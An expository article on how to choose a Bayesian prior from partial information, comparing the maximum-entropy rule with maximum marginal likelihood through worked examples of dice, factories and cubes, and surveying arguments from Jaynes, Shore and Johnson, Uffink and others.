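# Choosing a Prior from Partial Information: Least Information or Most Probable Evidence

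## The problem of choosing a prior from partial information

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability distribution that a person holds over an unknown quantity before using the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to yield a new distribution, the posterior. What people know beforehand is seldom enough to determine a prior. For example, if someone knows only that a die has an expected value of 4.5, infinitely many distributions over its six faces fit. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed two general ways to choose a prior in such cases. The maximum-entropy rule selects the distribution that adds the least information to what the person already knows. Maximum marginal likelihood, also called type II maximum likelihood, selects the distribution under which the available evidence is most probable.

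### Bayes' theorem in a factory

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* works through an example in which a factory has three machines. They make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, and 4%, 2% and 4% of their output, respectively, is faulty. An inspector picks one item at random from the day's 6,000, finds that it is faulty, and wants to know which machine made it.

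The production figures give the three machines prior probabilities of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, which here is the machine's fault rate. Likelihoods need not add up to one, because they are not a distribution over the machines. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood and adding the three products gives the marginal likelihood, which is 1/30, or about 0.033. This is the probability that an item is faulty when the inspector doesn't know which machine made it. Dividing each product by that total gives the posterior.

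| Machine | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/6 | 0.04 | 0.0067 | 0.20 |
| Second | 2/6 | 0.02 | 0.0067 | 0.20 |
| Third | 3/6 | 0.04 | 0.0200 | 0.60 |

The same calculation is easy to do by counting items. On an average day the factory makes 200 faulty items: 40 from the first machine, 40 from the second and 120 from the third. Conditioning on a fault means ruling out the 5,800 sound items and rescaling, so each machine's posterior probability is its share of the 200 faulty items.

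This result depends on the production figures. If the inspector had no records and gave each machine a prior probability of 1/3, the third machine's posterior probability would be 0.40 instead of 0.60 on the same evidence.

### Three kinds of partial information

Some prior knowledge is too vague to use mathematically, so the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), limited the problem to what he called testable information. Information is testable if, for any proposed prior, there is a procedure to determine whether the prior agrees with it. For example, the statements that a parameter is below 6 and that it has at least a 90% probability of exceeding 10 are both testable, although Jaynes admitted it is less clear how the second could lead to a unique prior. As an example of vague information, he imagined hearing that a man named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that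 the parameter might exceed 100. This is relevant if Jones is a good judge, but Jaynes knew of no method that could use it.

Numerical information about a die can take at least three forms, and much of the disagreement over the two rules comes from confusing these forms with one another.

A known expected value is a constraint, meaning a condition on the distribution itself. If a die's faces have probabilities p₁ to p₆, the constraint might be that 1p₁ + 2p₂ + … + 6p₆ = 4.5. This excludes a fair die, which has an expected value of 3.5.

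A reported average of past trials describes rolls that have already happened. Suppose someone rolls a die twice and reports an average of 4.5. The two rolls must add up to nine, which happens with a fair die one time in nine, or in four of the 36 possible sequences (3–6, 4–5, 5–4 and 6–3). The report therefore does not rule out a fair die, and a person who was already sure that the die was fair should still expect 3.5 from the next roll. A commenter on *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a Bayesian can condition on such a report by starting with probabilities for whole sequences of results, discarding every sequence with a different average, and working out the probability of the next result from the sequences that remain.

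A full set of individual observations lists each roll. The list determines the average, but different lists can have the same average. If a thousand rolls average 4.5, for example, the list might show that the die never landed on two, which we could not learn from the average alone.

Writers on maximum entropy often pass from a reported average to an expected value without comment. In one of Jaynes's examples, an impurity atom sits at one of many sites in a crystal, and a certain function of its position averaged 0.3 over "many previous instances". He then requires the function's expected value to be 0.3. *Is the Carli index flawed?*, a paper on retail price indices, is more explicit, specifying that its die has been rolled often enough for sampling variation not to matter. Treating the average as the expected value is then reasonable, but with only two rolls it would be a substantial assumption.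 Bayes' theorem does not supply this step, so it needs its own name, the constraint rule.

### Entropy and the two rules

Entropy, in the sense that the engineer Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is a measure of the uncertainty in a distribution:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. For a fair die, each of the six terms is (1/6) × log₂ 6, and the total is 2.585 bits. A loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each other face one time in ten has an entropy of (0.5 × 1) + 5 × (0.1 × 3.322), or 2.161 bits. A die certain to land on six has an entropy of zero.

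The loaded die has an expected value of 4.5, but other dice can have the same expected value. A die that shows only three, four, five and six, equally often, has 2 bits of entropy, and a die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, has 1 bit. Jaynes's solution for an expected value of 4.5, in which the probabilities rise smoothly from one to six, has about 2.33 bits, the most of any distribution with that expected value.

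Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution p departs from another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log (pᵢ / qᵢ)

The loaded die's relative entropy to the fair die is 0.424 bits, which equals the difference between their entropies. This equality holds whenever q is uniform, so the distribution with the highest entropy then also has the lowest relative entropy to q. Relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The fair die's relative entropy to the loaded one is 0.350 bits. When the natural starting point of a problem is not uniform, q serves as the reference measure against which one counts the information in p.

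The two rules are then short to state:

- Maximum-entropy rule: among the distributions that meet the constraints, choose the one with the highest entropy, or the lowest relative entropy to a reference measure.
- Maximum marginal likelihood: among the candidate priors, choose the one that gives the observed data the highest marginal likelihood.

Suppose the factory loses its production records and the inspector remembers only that the third machine makes half the output. The first two machines could split the other half in any proportion. The maximum-entropy rule divides it evenly, giving a prior of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The inspector can calculate this prior before seeing any item, then condition on the fault to get posterior probabilities of about 0.29, 0.14 and 0.57.

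The inspector can use maximum marginal likelihood only after seeing the faulty item. If the first machine's prior probability is p₁, the marginal likelihood is 0.03 + 0.02p₁. This is largest when p₁ is 1/2, so the chosen prior is 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The second machine in fact makes a third of the output, but it now has a probability of zero, which conditioning can't raise. This example shows the rule at its worst, because there is only one observation and no limit on how the free half is divided between the first two machines. Statisticians who use the rule usually have many observations and consider only a narrow family of priors.

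### Two meanings of "most likely"

People describe both rules as choosing the "most likely" distribution, which can mean two things. It can mean the distribution that makes the evidence most probable, or the distribution that is itself most probable given the evidence.

A bag holds ten dice, nine of them fair and one loaded as above, so that it lands on six half the time. Someone draws a die at random, rolls it once and gets a six. That result has a probability of 1/2 under the loaded distribution and 1/6 under the fair one, so the loaded distribution makes the evidence three times as probable. But fair dice are nine times as common in the bag. The product of prior and likelihood is 0.15 for a fair die and 0.05 for the loaded one, so the probability that the die is fair is 3/4. A second six makes the odds even. After a third, the probability that the die is loaded is 3/4, and the loaded distribution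 is "most likely" in both senses.

The first claim is a comparison of P(E | D) across candidate distributions D, where E is the evidence, and the second is a comparison of P(D | E). By Bayes' theorem, P(D | E) is proportional to P(E | D)P(D), so the two orderings must agree if every candidate has the same prior probability P(D). Otherwise the orderings may differ. In the factory example, the first machine has twice the likelihood of the second but the same posterior probability.

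Maximum marginal likelihood makes a claim of the first sort only. The prior it selects may be a poor bet, as the inspector's was.

*Entropy and its Application to Urban Systems* makes a different mistake in describing the maximum-entropy distribution as the one "most likely to be 'true'". It first describes a gambler who bets on a total of seven from two dice because six of the 36 combinations produce it, more than for any other total. That bet rests on a count of equally probable combinations, but the claim about truth would need prior probabilities for the distributions themselves, which the count does not provide. Jaynes made a more careful claim. He held that if the constraints in the calculation are all the ones actually at work, the maximum-entropy distribution is the set of frequencies most likely to turn up in a long experiment, because it can come about in the greatest number of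 ways. Even this link between entropy and the probability of a distribution assumes that the individual outcomes were equally probable to begin with, as the economist Jacob Marschak (1974) noted in *Entropy, Economics, Physics*.

### From Laplace to Jaynes, Robbins and Good

That assumption is much older than entropy. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, in English 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases, where "we may be equally undecided about" each case. Later writers called this idea the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. Laplace's example has three urns, one with only black balls and two with only white. To someone who does not know which is which, a ball from the third urn is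 black with probability 1/3. Learning that the first urn holds white balls raises this to 1/2, and learning that the second does too makes it certain that the ball is black.

The answer the principle gives depends on how one divides up the cases. Laplace discussed the chance of at least one head in two throws of a coin. Counting four equally possible sequences gives 3/4. Jean d'Alembert had counted only three cases, reasoning that a head on the first throw ends the game, and got 2/3. Laplace could correct him because a head on the first throw has a probability of 1/2 and the other two cases have 1/4 each. Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism cannot make this correction.

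Indifference also does not settle what to do once some information favours one outcome. Marschak compared two ways of extending it. Suppose there are two outcomes and the first has a probability of at least 2/3. Treating every value from 2/3 to 1 as equally credible gives an average of 5/6, which Marschak called the "Laplace" estimate. Maximum entropy gives 2/3, the value closest to an even split that the constraint allows. If the probability is instead at most 2/3, the two estimates are 1/3 and 1/2. Both approaches can claim to treat the possibilities evenly, but the first spreads belief over distributions and the second spreads it over outcomes.

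Jaynes took the second course. Holmes recounts in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes came across Shannon's work as a graduate student of statistical mechanics, and in 1957 proposed maximising entropy as a general principle of inference. The principle still gave equal probabilities for total ignorance, and partial information entered as constraints. His 1968 paper applied the principle to priors. Its basic demand was that two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. This put him at odds with subjective Bayesians such as Leonard Savage, who thought two such people could reasonably differ, and with the orthodox statisticians who refused to use a prior unless frequency data supported it.

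The statistician Herbert Robbins worked on empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data and then applies Bayes' rule. The National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Ellis Robbins* (2024) dates this work to between 1951 and 1956. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), Robbins treated the prior as a real distribution that generates a new parameter in each of a long series of similar problems. He wrote that this distribution is usually unknown and that adopting "arbitrary rules" for its form, as the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had done, does not remove this difficulty, though past observations might.

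His main example was counts that follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for events such as accidents. To estimate the underlying rate for someone with x accidents, his formula divides the number of people who had x + 1 accidents by the number who had x, then multiplies the result by x + 1. If 1,000 drivers had no accidents and 200 had one, the estimate for a driver with a clean record is 0.2, whereas the driver's own record alone would suggest zero. The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the prior. In one example, Robbins calculated that a statistician who knew the prior could cut the expected squared error to an eleventh of what the raw counts give. He left open whether his formula achieves the full gain. The formula uses observed frequencies and involves no maximisation, although Robbins had published an abstract in 1950 on estimating a prior by a generalised form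 of maximum likelihood.

I. J. Good came to similar ideas as a committed Bayesian. He trained as a pure mathematician, and Zabell, in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, traces his change of outlook to wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where he assisted Alan Turing on the German naval Enigma. Good worked with priors that had unknown parameters of their own. One can place a further prior on those parameters and average over them, which is hierarchical Bayes, or fix them at the values that maximize the marginal likelihood of the data, which Good named type II maximum likelihood.

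## The maximum-entropy rule and the arguments for it

Anyone who has stated their constraints can calculate the maximum-entropy prior, so most of the debate is about why they should use it. Jaynes recommended it as an honest statement of what one knows. Later writers derived it from consistency requirements, or showed that it gives the best guaranteed result in a certain forecasting game.

### Deriving the distribution

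Jaynes's die has an expected value of 4.5. The problem is to find six probabilities, p₁ to p₆, that maximise −Σ pₖ ln pₖ while adding up to one and satisfying Σ k pₖ = 4.5. Natural logarithms make the calculus simpler and change only the unit of entropy. The standard technique, due to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is to multiply each condition by an unknown constant and add it to the quantity one wants to maximise:

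L = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ + α(Σ pₖ − 1) + λ(Σ k pₖ − 4.5)

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each probability is zero:

−ln pₖ − 1 + α + λk = 0

The logarithm of pₖ is therefore a constant plus λk, which makes pₖ proportional to e^(λk). Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one:

pₖ = e^(λk) / Z, where Z = e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^(6λ)

Only λ is unknown, and the expected value determines it. If λ is zero, the die is fair and the expected value is 3.5. Raising λ moves probability towards the higher faces, and the expected value reaches 4.5 when λ is about 0.371. The probabilities of faces one to six are then about 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

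Each of these probabilities is about 1.45 times the one before. The ratio is constant because the distribution has the highest entropy possible for its expected value. Moving a little probability from two to three, and the same amount from four to three, leaves the expected value unchanged. At the maximum, neither this small shift nor its reverse can raise the entropy, so p₃² = p₂p₄, which means p₃/p₂ = p₄/p₃. The same reasoning applies to any three neighbouring faces.

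Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, give the recipe for any number of constraints. If functions f₁, f₂, … must have expected values F₁, F₂, …, then p(x) is proportional to exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …), with one multiplier for each constraint. Distributions of this form make up an exponential family. A non-uniform reference measure multiplies the exponential. Ferro and colleagues describe the required values as "sample means", so their recipe applies the constraint rule before maximizing entropy.

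### Honesty about what one knows

Jaynes thought a prior should agree with what a person knows and assume nothing more. He described the maximum-entropy distribution as the one that "assumes the least" and called estimates based on it "maximally noncommittal" about everything except the constraint.

Jaynes illustrated this with a crystal in which the cosine of an atom's position, suitably scaled, had averaged 0.3. He used the resulting prior to estimate the squared sine. With no information the estimate would be 0.50, and this weak constraint moved it only to 0.48. The standard deviation of 0.35 showed that the estimate was unreliable, since the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.83. When he supposed instead that the cosine had averaged 0.95, a stronger constraint, the estimate fell to 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12.

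The argument also has an exact form. Let P* be the maximum-entropy distribution and P any other distribution with the same expected value. Then

H(P*) − H(P) = D(P‖P*)

If P has less entropy than P*, the difference is the information that P adds to P*. The loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each other face one time in ten has 0.17 bits less entropy than P*. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, has 1.33 bits less. Adopting the first as a prior means claiming that the five lower faces are equally probable, and adopting the second means claiming that four of the faces never come up. Someone who knows only the expected value has no grounds for either claim.

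But P* also implies that a six is 6.4 times as probable as a one, which nobody told the reasoner. Any single distribution has such implications, so Jaynes's claim must be that P* adds the least information as entropy measures it. Doyle (1982), in *Why maximize entropy?*, saw a danger in claims like this because "any point is the location of the maximum of some function."

For example, the measure 1 − Σ pₖ² is also zero when an outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally probable. Maximising it for the same die gives probabilities of about 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310, which rise in equal steps instead of by a constant ratio. By this measure, Jaynes's distribution is less uncertain than this one, so it includes information that was not given.

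Shannon derived his measure of uncertainty from axioms, including one about how uncertainty adds up when a choice is made in stages. Dimitrov objects in *On Shannon-Jaynes Entropy and Fisher Information* that Shannon never showed this axiom to be necessary. Honesty may be a good reason to assume as little as possible, but it isn't a reason to prefer one measure of how much we assume over another.

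### Deriving the rule from axioms

John Shore and Rodney Johnson (1980) asked what a rule must be like to give the same answer whenever a problem can be solved in two ways, without addressing what information is. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list five axioms for such a rule, but *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"* (2019) points out that the last was added later.

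| Axiom | Requirement | Rules it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The constraints lead to a single answer | Rules that can end in a tie |
| Permutation invariance | Relabelling the outcomes relabels the answer and has no other effect | Rules that favour an outcome for its name or its place in a list |
| Subset independence | Separate groups of outcomes give the same answer whether one treats them separately or as a whole | Rules under which a fact about the odds between one and three changes the odds between two and four |
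| System independence | Separate information about separate systems gives the same answer whether one treats the systems separately or together | Rules under which a constraint on one die changes the probabilities for another |
| Maximality | With no information, all outcomes are equally probable | Rules that prefer some outcomes from the start |

According to Jizba and Korbel, the first three axioms imply that the rule maximises a sum of some function of each outcome's probability, or something equivalent to such a sum. Shore and Johnson concluded that system independence then leaves only Shannon's entropy, or relative entropy if the starting distribution isn't uniform.

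Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská (1990) assumed less about the form of the rule. They considered any procedure that takes a set of permitted distributions and returns one distribution, whether or not it maximises anything. Landes (2015), in *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II*, states their result. If the permitted set is closed, convex and not empty, only the maximum-entropy rule satisfies all six of these principles:

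- Renaming: the names of the possibilities make no difference.
- Irrelevance: knowledge that has nothing to do with the question makes no difference to the answer.
- Obstinacy: learning something that one's distribution already satisfies changes nothing.
- Relativisation: if the probability of a proposition is known, knowledge about the cases where it is false does not affect the probabilities of the cases where it is true.
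- Independence: if someone knows how probable each of two propositions is given a third, and knows of no further connection between the two, they are independent given the third.
- Continuity: a slight change in the constraints changes the answer only slightly.

The "Laplace" estimate that Marschak described averages over all the permitted distributions. With two possible outcomes and no constraint, both this estimate and maximum entropy give the first outcome a probability of 1/2. If we then learn that the probability is at most 2/3, maximum entropy stays at 1/2, but the Laplace estimate falls to 1/3. The Laplace estimate therefore violates obstinacy, because 1/2 already satisfied the new constraint.

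Averaging also depends on which propositions one mentions. If the probability of rain is at least 2/3, the average is 5/6. Adding a second proposition about which nothing is known, such as whether a stranger owns a cat, gives four combinations instead of two, and averaging over all the distributions on them reduces the probability of rain to 11/14, or about 0.79. Maximum entropy gives 2/3 with or without the second proposition. Landes calls this property language invariance.

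Such results justify the rule only if the principles are really common sense, as Landes acknowledges. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argued that a single common-sense principle is enough to characterise the rule. But obstinacy, at least, has consequences that a sensible person might reject. Landes asks whether someone who learns only that a probability lies between 0 and 0.5 should settle on 0.5, the upper limit of that range. The maximum-entropy rule gives 0.5 because it already gave that value before there was any information.

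### The wider family of rules

Jos Uffink attacked the consistency arguments more directly. Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argued that the proofs of uniqueness are either flawed or rely on unreasonably strong assumptions. He found that a whole family of rules satisfies the reasonable part of the requirements. Each rule in the family maximises

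(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

for some positive number q. This is equivalent to maximising what is known as a Rényi entropy. As q approaches 1, the rule becomes the ordinary maximum-entropy rule. When q is 2, it minimises the sum of squared probabilities, which gives the equal-step distribution for Jaynes's die.

The dispute is about system independence. Suppose someone knows only that each of two coins has a probability of 0.7 of landing heads. The rules choose these joint distributions:

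| Rule | Both heads | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1/2 | 0.504 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.104 |
| Shannon (q = 1) | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.090 |
| q = 2 | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.050 |

All three rules give each coin alone a probability of 0.7, so they all satisfy system independence as the table of axioms states it. But only Shannon's entropy makes the coins independent of each other. Shore and Johnson assumed in their proof that the joint distribution must be the product of the separate ones, which Jizba and Korbel regard as an additional axiom. Jizba and Korbel write that having no information about an interaction "is not the same as having no correlations".

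This is true of the coins, but a prior describes what someone should expect, and the other rules look worse for that purpose. If q is 2, seeing the first coin land heads reduces the probability of heads on the second from 0.70 to 0.64. If q is 1/2, it raises the probability to 0.72. The information gives no reason to expect a connection in either direction, and it doesn't determine q. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) object to such rules in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data* because the rules fail to multiply probabilities for independent events when no data link the events.

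Dimitrov defends Shannon's entropy without directly requiring independence. He imagines two researchers who each measure the average of a different variable. Each updates on their own result and then on the other's. A third researcher, who has done no experiments, updates on both results at once. Dimitrov requires all three to finish with the same distribution, and shows that among these rules only Shannon's relative entropy guarantees this.

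In the coin example, someone who starts with equal probabilities and uses the q = 2 rule gives two heads a probability of 0.49 after learning about the coins one at a time, but 0.45 after learning about both together. It seems fair to require an updating rule to give the same answer either way. However, Dimitrov admits that even Shannon's entropy can fail a similar test if the researchers measure different functions of the same variable.

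Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, accept Uffink's point that the weaker axiom leaves a family of rules, but argue that q must have the same value everywhere. They argue that it can't depend on the person, because people with the same information should reach the same conclusions. Nor can it depend on the system, because if two independent systems had different values of q, no single value would work for both together. A system in a distant galaxy is independent of everything here, so in their view every system on Earth must share its value. They choose q = 1 because Jaynes had shown that maximum entropy with this value leads to the standard theory of heat, which has been extremely successful.

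The last step is empirical, so the argument no longer rests on consistency alone. It also requires a single entropy that works for every problem, and Uffink's supporters deny that there is one. Ferro and colleagues recommend other values of q for strongly correlated systems, in which combining two parts does not multiply their numbers of possible states.

Shannon's entropy can handle at least some of these cases. Suppose two coins are joined so that they can't both land tails. That leaves three possible states, and with no other information the ordinary rule gives each a probability of 1/3. If the first coin lands tails, the second must land heads. This correlation comes from the list of possible states, so the entropy doesn't need to change. A different q might still be convenient when nobody knows which states are possible, but then there must be a reason for choosing its value. *Learn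 your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes that no such parameter should be inferable from a uniform distribution. This favours Rényi's version of the family over equivalent formulas, but it doesn't favour any particular prior, because the same distribution maximizes all of them for a given q.

Jizba and Korbel also give an example where they think Shannon's entropy goes wrong. Two two-state quantum particles are entangled if their joint state cannot be described as a mixture of separate states. The only data are the average of a joint measurement, on a scale from −1 to 1. For averages between about 0.41 and 0.5, maximizing Shannon's entropy selects an entangled state even though an unentangled one fits the data. This does not happen when q is 2 or more. The example may show that maximum entropy is a poor way to detect entanglement, but it isn't a case of separate information about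 separate systems, because the measurement involves both particles at once.

Uffink was right that the weak form of system independence does not single out Shannon's entropy. That entropy is singled out by the further principle that beliefs about two things should be independent unless there is a reason to connect them. Paris and Vencovská explicitly include a version of this principle among their six, so their theorem does not have the gap in Shore and Johnson's proof. The principle is plausible for a prior, but rejecting it is not inconsistent.

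### A forecasting game

The game argument gives the entropy of a prior a practical meaning. A forecaster assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The log score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurs, and the loss is the negative of that score. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 1/2 loses one bit, and one who gave it 1/8 loses three.

*Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* (Topsøe, 1979) describes the game in terms of codes. An observer picks a code for reporting outcomes, nature picks any distribution that fits the constraints, and the observer's loss is the average message length. The best code for a distribution gives each outcome a word whose length is minus the logarithm of its probability, so probable outcomes get short words. Topsøe proved that if the permitted set is convex and has a finite maximum entropy, the observer's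 best strategy is to use the code that is best for the maximum-entropy distribution.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof for constraints on expected values. Let P* be the maximum-entropy distribution for Jaynes's die. If face k comes up, a forecaster who announced P* loses

−log pₖ* = log Z − λk

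The loss depends on the face only through the term λk, so its expected value depends only on the expected value of k. Every permitted die has an expected value of 4.5, so whichever of them nature chooses, the expected loss is

log Z − 4.5λ

This is 2.33 bits, the entropy of P* itself.

It remains to show that no other forecast guarantees a smaller loss. Nature is free to choose P*, and when P* is the true distribution, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is P*. Any other forecast therefore has an expected loss above 2.33 bits in at least one permitted case. The table compares four forecasts, with expected losses in bits:

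| Forecast | If only fours and fives occur | If six occurs half the time | If P* is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fours and fives only | 1.00 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Six half the time | 3.32 | 2.16 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Fair die | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| P* | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

A forecaster who guesses the true distribution correctly does better than P*, but risks doing much worse if the guess is wrong. The fair-die forecast also has the same loss in every case, so a constant loss makes a forecast optimal only if it is also the lowest loss that any forecast can guarantee.

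Doyle worked out an informal version in which God picks the true distribution and a disinterested party draws the outcome from it. The forecaster receives the logarithm of the ratio of their probability for that outcome to its probability under a uniform distribution. For Jaynes's die, a forecaster who announces P* expects to gain 0.26 bits a roll whichever distribution God picks.

This argument bases the case for least information on the probability that a prior gives to future outcomes. When a forecaster uses the same distribution for every roll, the log scores add up to the logarithm of the probability assigned to the whole sequence. If a hundred rolls average exactly 4.5, P* gives that sequence a probability more than 50 million times as high as the fair-die forecast does, whichever faces came up. So someone who cares only about making the evidence probable can have a reason to maximise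 entropy before seeing any of it. This protects them against the worst permitted distribution, whereas maximum marginal likelihood fits the data that occurred.

The guarantee depends on the shape of the permitted set. If a constraint is an inequality, the expected loss may vary, and a figure such as 2.33 bits becomes its upper limit. For example, suppose an outcome has a probability of at least 2/3 and the forecast is exactly 2/3. The expected loss is 0.92 bits if the true probability is 2/3, and 0.58 bits if the outcome is certain.

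If the set of permitted distributions isn't convex, maximizing entropy may not minimize the worst-case expected loss. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% of the time or 10% of the time. The two distributions have equal entropy, and announcing the wrong one has an expected loss of 3.0 bits. Announcing 50%, which is not a permitted distribution, has an expected loss of one bit in either case.

The choice of logarithmic loss also matters. Grünwald and Dawid show that, under fairly general conditions, other loss functions have their own entropies, and that maximising the corresponding entropy gives the best worst-case forecast. For the quadratic or Brier score, which uses the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, that entropy is 1 − Σ pₖ². Under this score, the best worst-case forecast for Jaynes's die is the equal-step distribution, so the q = 2 rule has a worst-case guarantee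 too.

Doyle chose the logarithm because surprises from independent events should add up and because it "feels like the right thing to do". He later added a better reason, which he credited to Roger Rosenkrantz. Roughly, the logarithm is the only payment based solely on the probability of the actual outcome under which someone who knows the true distribution always does best by announcing it. The Brier score also rewards announcing the true distribution, but it uses the probabilities of outcomes that didn't occur as well. Logarithmic loss measures the quantity that matters in coding and in gambling for long-run growth, but its use elsewhere needs a separate justification.

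Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy. They warn that preparing for the worst case has well-known problems, and that their result does not resolve the conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating. The worst-case approach treats nature as an opponent, although forecasts do not affect how dice land. A forecaster who has good reason to think some permitted distributions more plausible than others would do better on average by using that information.

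### Objective Bayesianism and caution in decisions

The philosopher Jon Williamson has made maximum entropy part of a general account of rational belief. *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Williamson and Landes, 2013) states the account's three norms. Degrees of belief should be probabilities, should fit the evidence about physical probabilities, and should otherwise "equivocate sufficiently" between the basic propositions a person can express. To equivocate is to keep one's probabilities close to equal, and entropy measures how close they are. "Sufficiently" leaves some room for judgement, so two people with the same evidence may differ slightly. The norm also depends on the person's language, because describing some possibilities more finely changes what counts as equal.

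Williamson argues for equivocation on grounds of caution. High-risk actions tend to require extreme degrees of belief. For example, a surgeon should be nearly certain of a diagnosis before removing an organ. If people hold extreme degrees of belief only when the evidence requires it, they will take fewer unnecessary risks. Unlike Jaynes's argument, this one does not require entropy to be a measure of information. It is also less abstract than the forecasting game, because it concerns the decisions people base on their beliefs.

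Yet which belief is cautious depends on the stakes of the decision. Suppose a doctor knows only that the probability of an infection is between 0 and 0.5, and that a dangerous drug is worth giving if the probability exceeds 0.3. Maximum entropy gives 0.5, so the doctor gives the drug. That belief is cautious if the untreated infection is the main danger, but if the drug is the main danger, a belief near zero, which the evidence also permits, would have been more cautious.

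Another objection is that evidence may not support any single distribution. For Jaynes's die, an expected value of 4.5 is compatible with a probability of six anywhere from 0, if only fours and fives occur, to 0.7, if all the remaining rolls are ones. Someone could keep the whole set of permitted distributions and apply Bayes' theorem to each when new data arrive. This approach, known as imprecise probability, distinguishes knowing that a coin is fair from knowing nothing about it, whereas maximum entropy gives heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases.

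Suppose someone offers to pay $3 if the die lands on six, in return for a stake of $1. The maximum-entropy distribution gives six a probability of 0.347, so the expected profit is about 4 cents, and a person who uses that distribution should accept. Across all the permitted distributions, the expected result ranges from a loss of $1 to a profit of $1.10. A person who wants to avoid the worst case should refuse, since refusing costs nothing.

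A person can choose an action from a set this wide by applying the worst-case rule to the bet itself, without first settling on one prior for every purpose. This answers defenders of a single prior, who can object that the set alone leaves many bets undecided and that people have to act anyway. Grünwald and Dawid's generalised entropy also applies the worst-case rule to the bet itself, and for this bet it is highest when the probability of six is 1/3 or less.

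## What least information means for a continuous parameter

A die has six faces, so a uniform distribution clearly gives each face the same probability. A continuous parameter, such as a length or a coin's bias, can take any value in a range, and probability can be spread evenly over a range in more than one way. Statisticians have therefore proposed several rules, each meant to add the least information.

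### The cube and the reference measure

In an example associated with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 feet, and we know nothing else about them. A flat prior on side length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side below 1 foot. A cube with a side below 1 foot has a face area below 1 square foot, and face areas run from 0 to 4 square feet, so a flat prior on area gives the same event a probability of 1/4. A flat prior on volume gives 1/8.

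If the sum in Shannon's formula is replaced with an integral, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, comparing entropies does not settle the choice between the two priors, because each has the higher entropy on the scale where it is flat. When x is side length, the prior that is flat on side length has an entropy of 1 bit and the prior that is flat on area has 0.72 bits. When x is area, they have 1.56 and 2 bits, respectively.

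Jaynes pointed out that Shannon's theorem covers only separate possibilities, and that nobody had derived the integral formula from anything. He derived a different one by starting with separate points and letting their number grow. Suppose N points lie along the range, and m(x) is the share of them per unit of length near x. A density p gives each point near x a probability of about p(x) / (N m(x)). The entropy of these probabilities is log N plus

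H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x) / m(x)] dx

The log N term is the same for every p, so only H affects the choice of p. H is minus the relative entropy of p to m, with m as the reference measure. Changing from side length to area multiplies p and m by the same factor, so H stays the same.

This makes the maximum-entropy rule consistent, but only once someone has supplied the reference measure m, because the rule can adjust m to fit constraints but can't choose it. With no constraints, H is highest when p equals m, so m is the prior of a person with no information. For the cube, an m that is uniform in side length gives 1/2, and one that is uniform in area gives 1/4.

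### Jaynes's answer from symmetry

Jaynes looked for the reference measure in the symmetries of the problem. If a change of description produces an equivalent problem, a person should assign the same prior to both problems. He called a set of such changes a transformation group.

A person who knows nothing about the size of the cubes is in the same position whether the ruler shows feet or metres, so the prior for the side length s must have the same form in both units. Only a density proportional to 1/s does. It gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a side between 2 and 4 inches is as probable as one between 1 and 2 inches. This makes the prior flat on the logarithm of s. The logarithm of the area is twice that of the side, so a prior that is flat on one is also flat on the other, and the disagreement between side and area disappears. Jaynes gave a similar argument for the rate of random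 events, using two observers whose watches run at different speeds.

The total of 1/s is infinite if sides can be arbitrarily small, which makes it what statisticians call an improper prior. Jaynes responded to this problem by saying that complete ignorance is an idealisation, since nobody is equally ignorant about every size from an atom to a galaxy, and that 1/s applies within the range of sizes about which we really are ignorant. The symmetry makes the probability of a side below 1 foot the same whether we calculate with side, area or volume, but that probability still depends on the limits of the range. It is 1/2 if the smallest cube has a side of half a foot, and 0.77 if the smallest has a side of a tenth of a foot.

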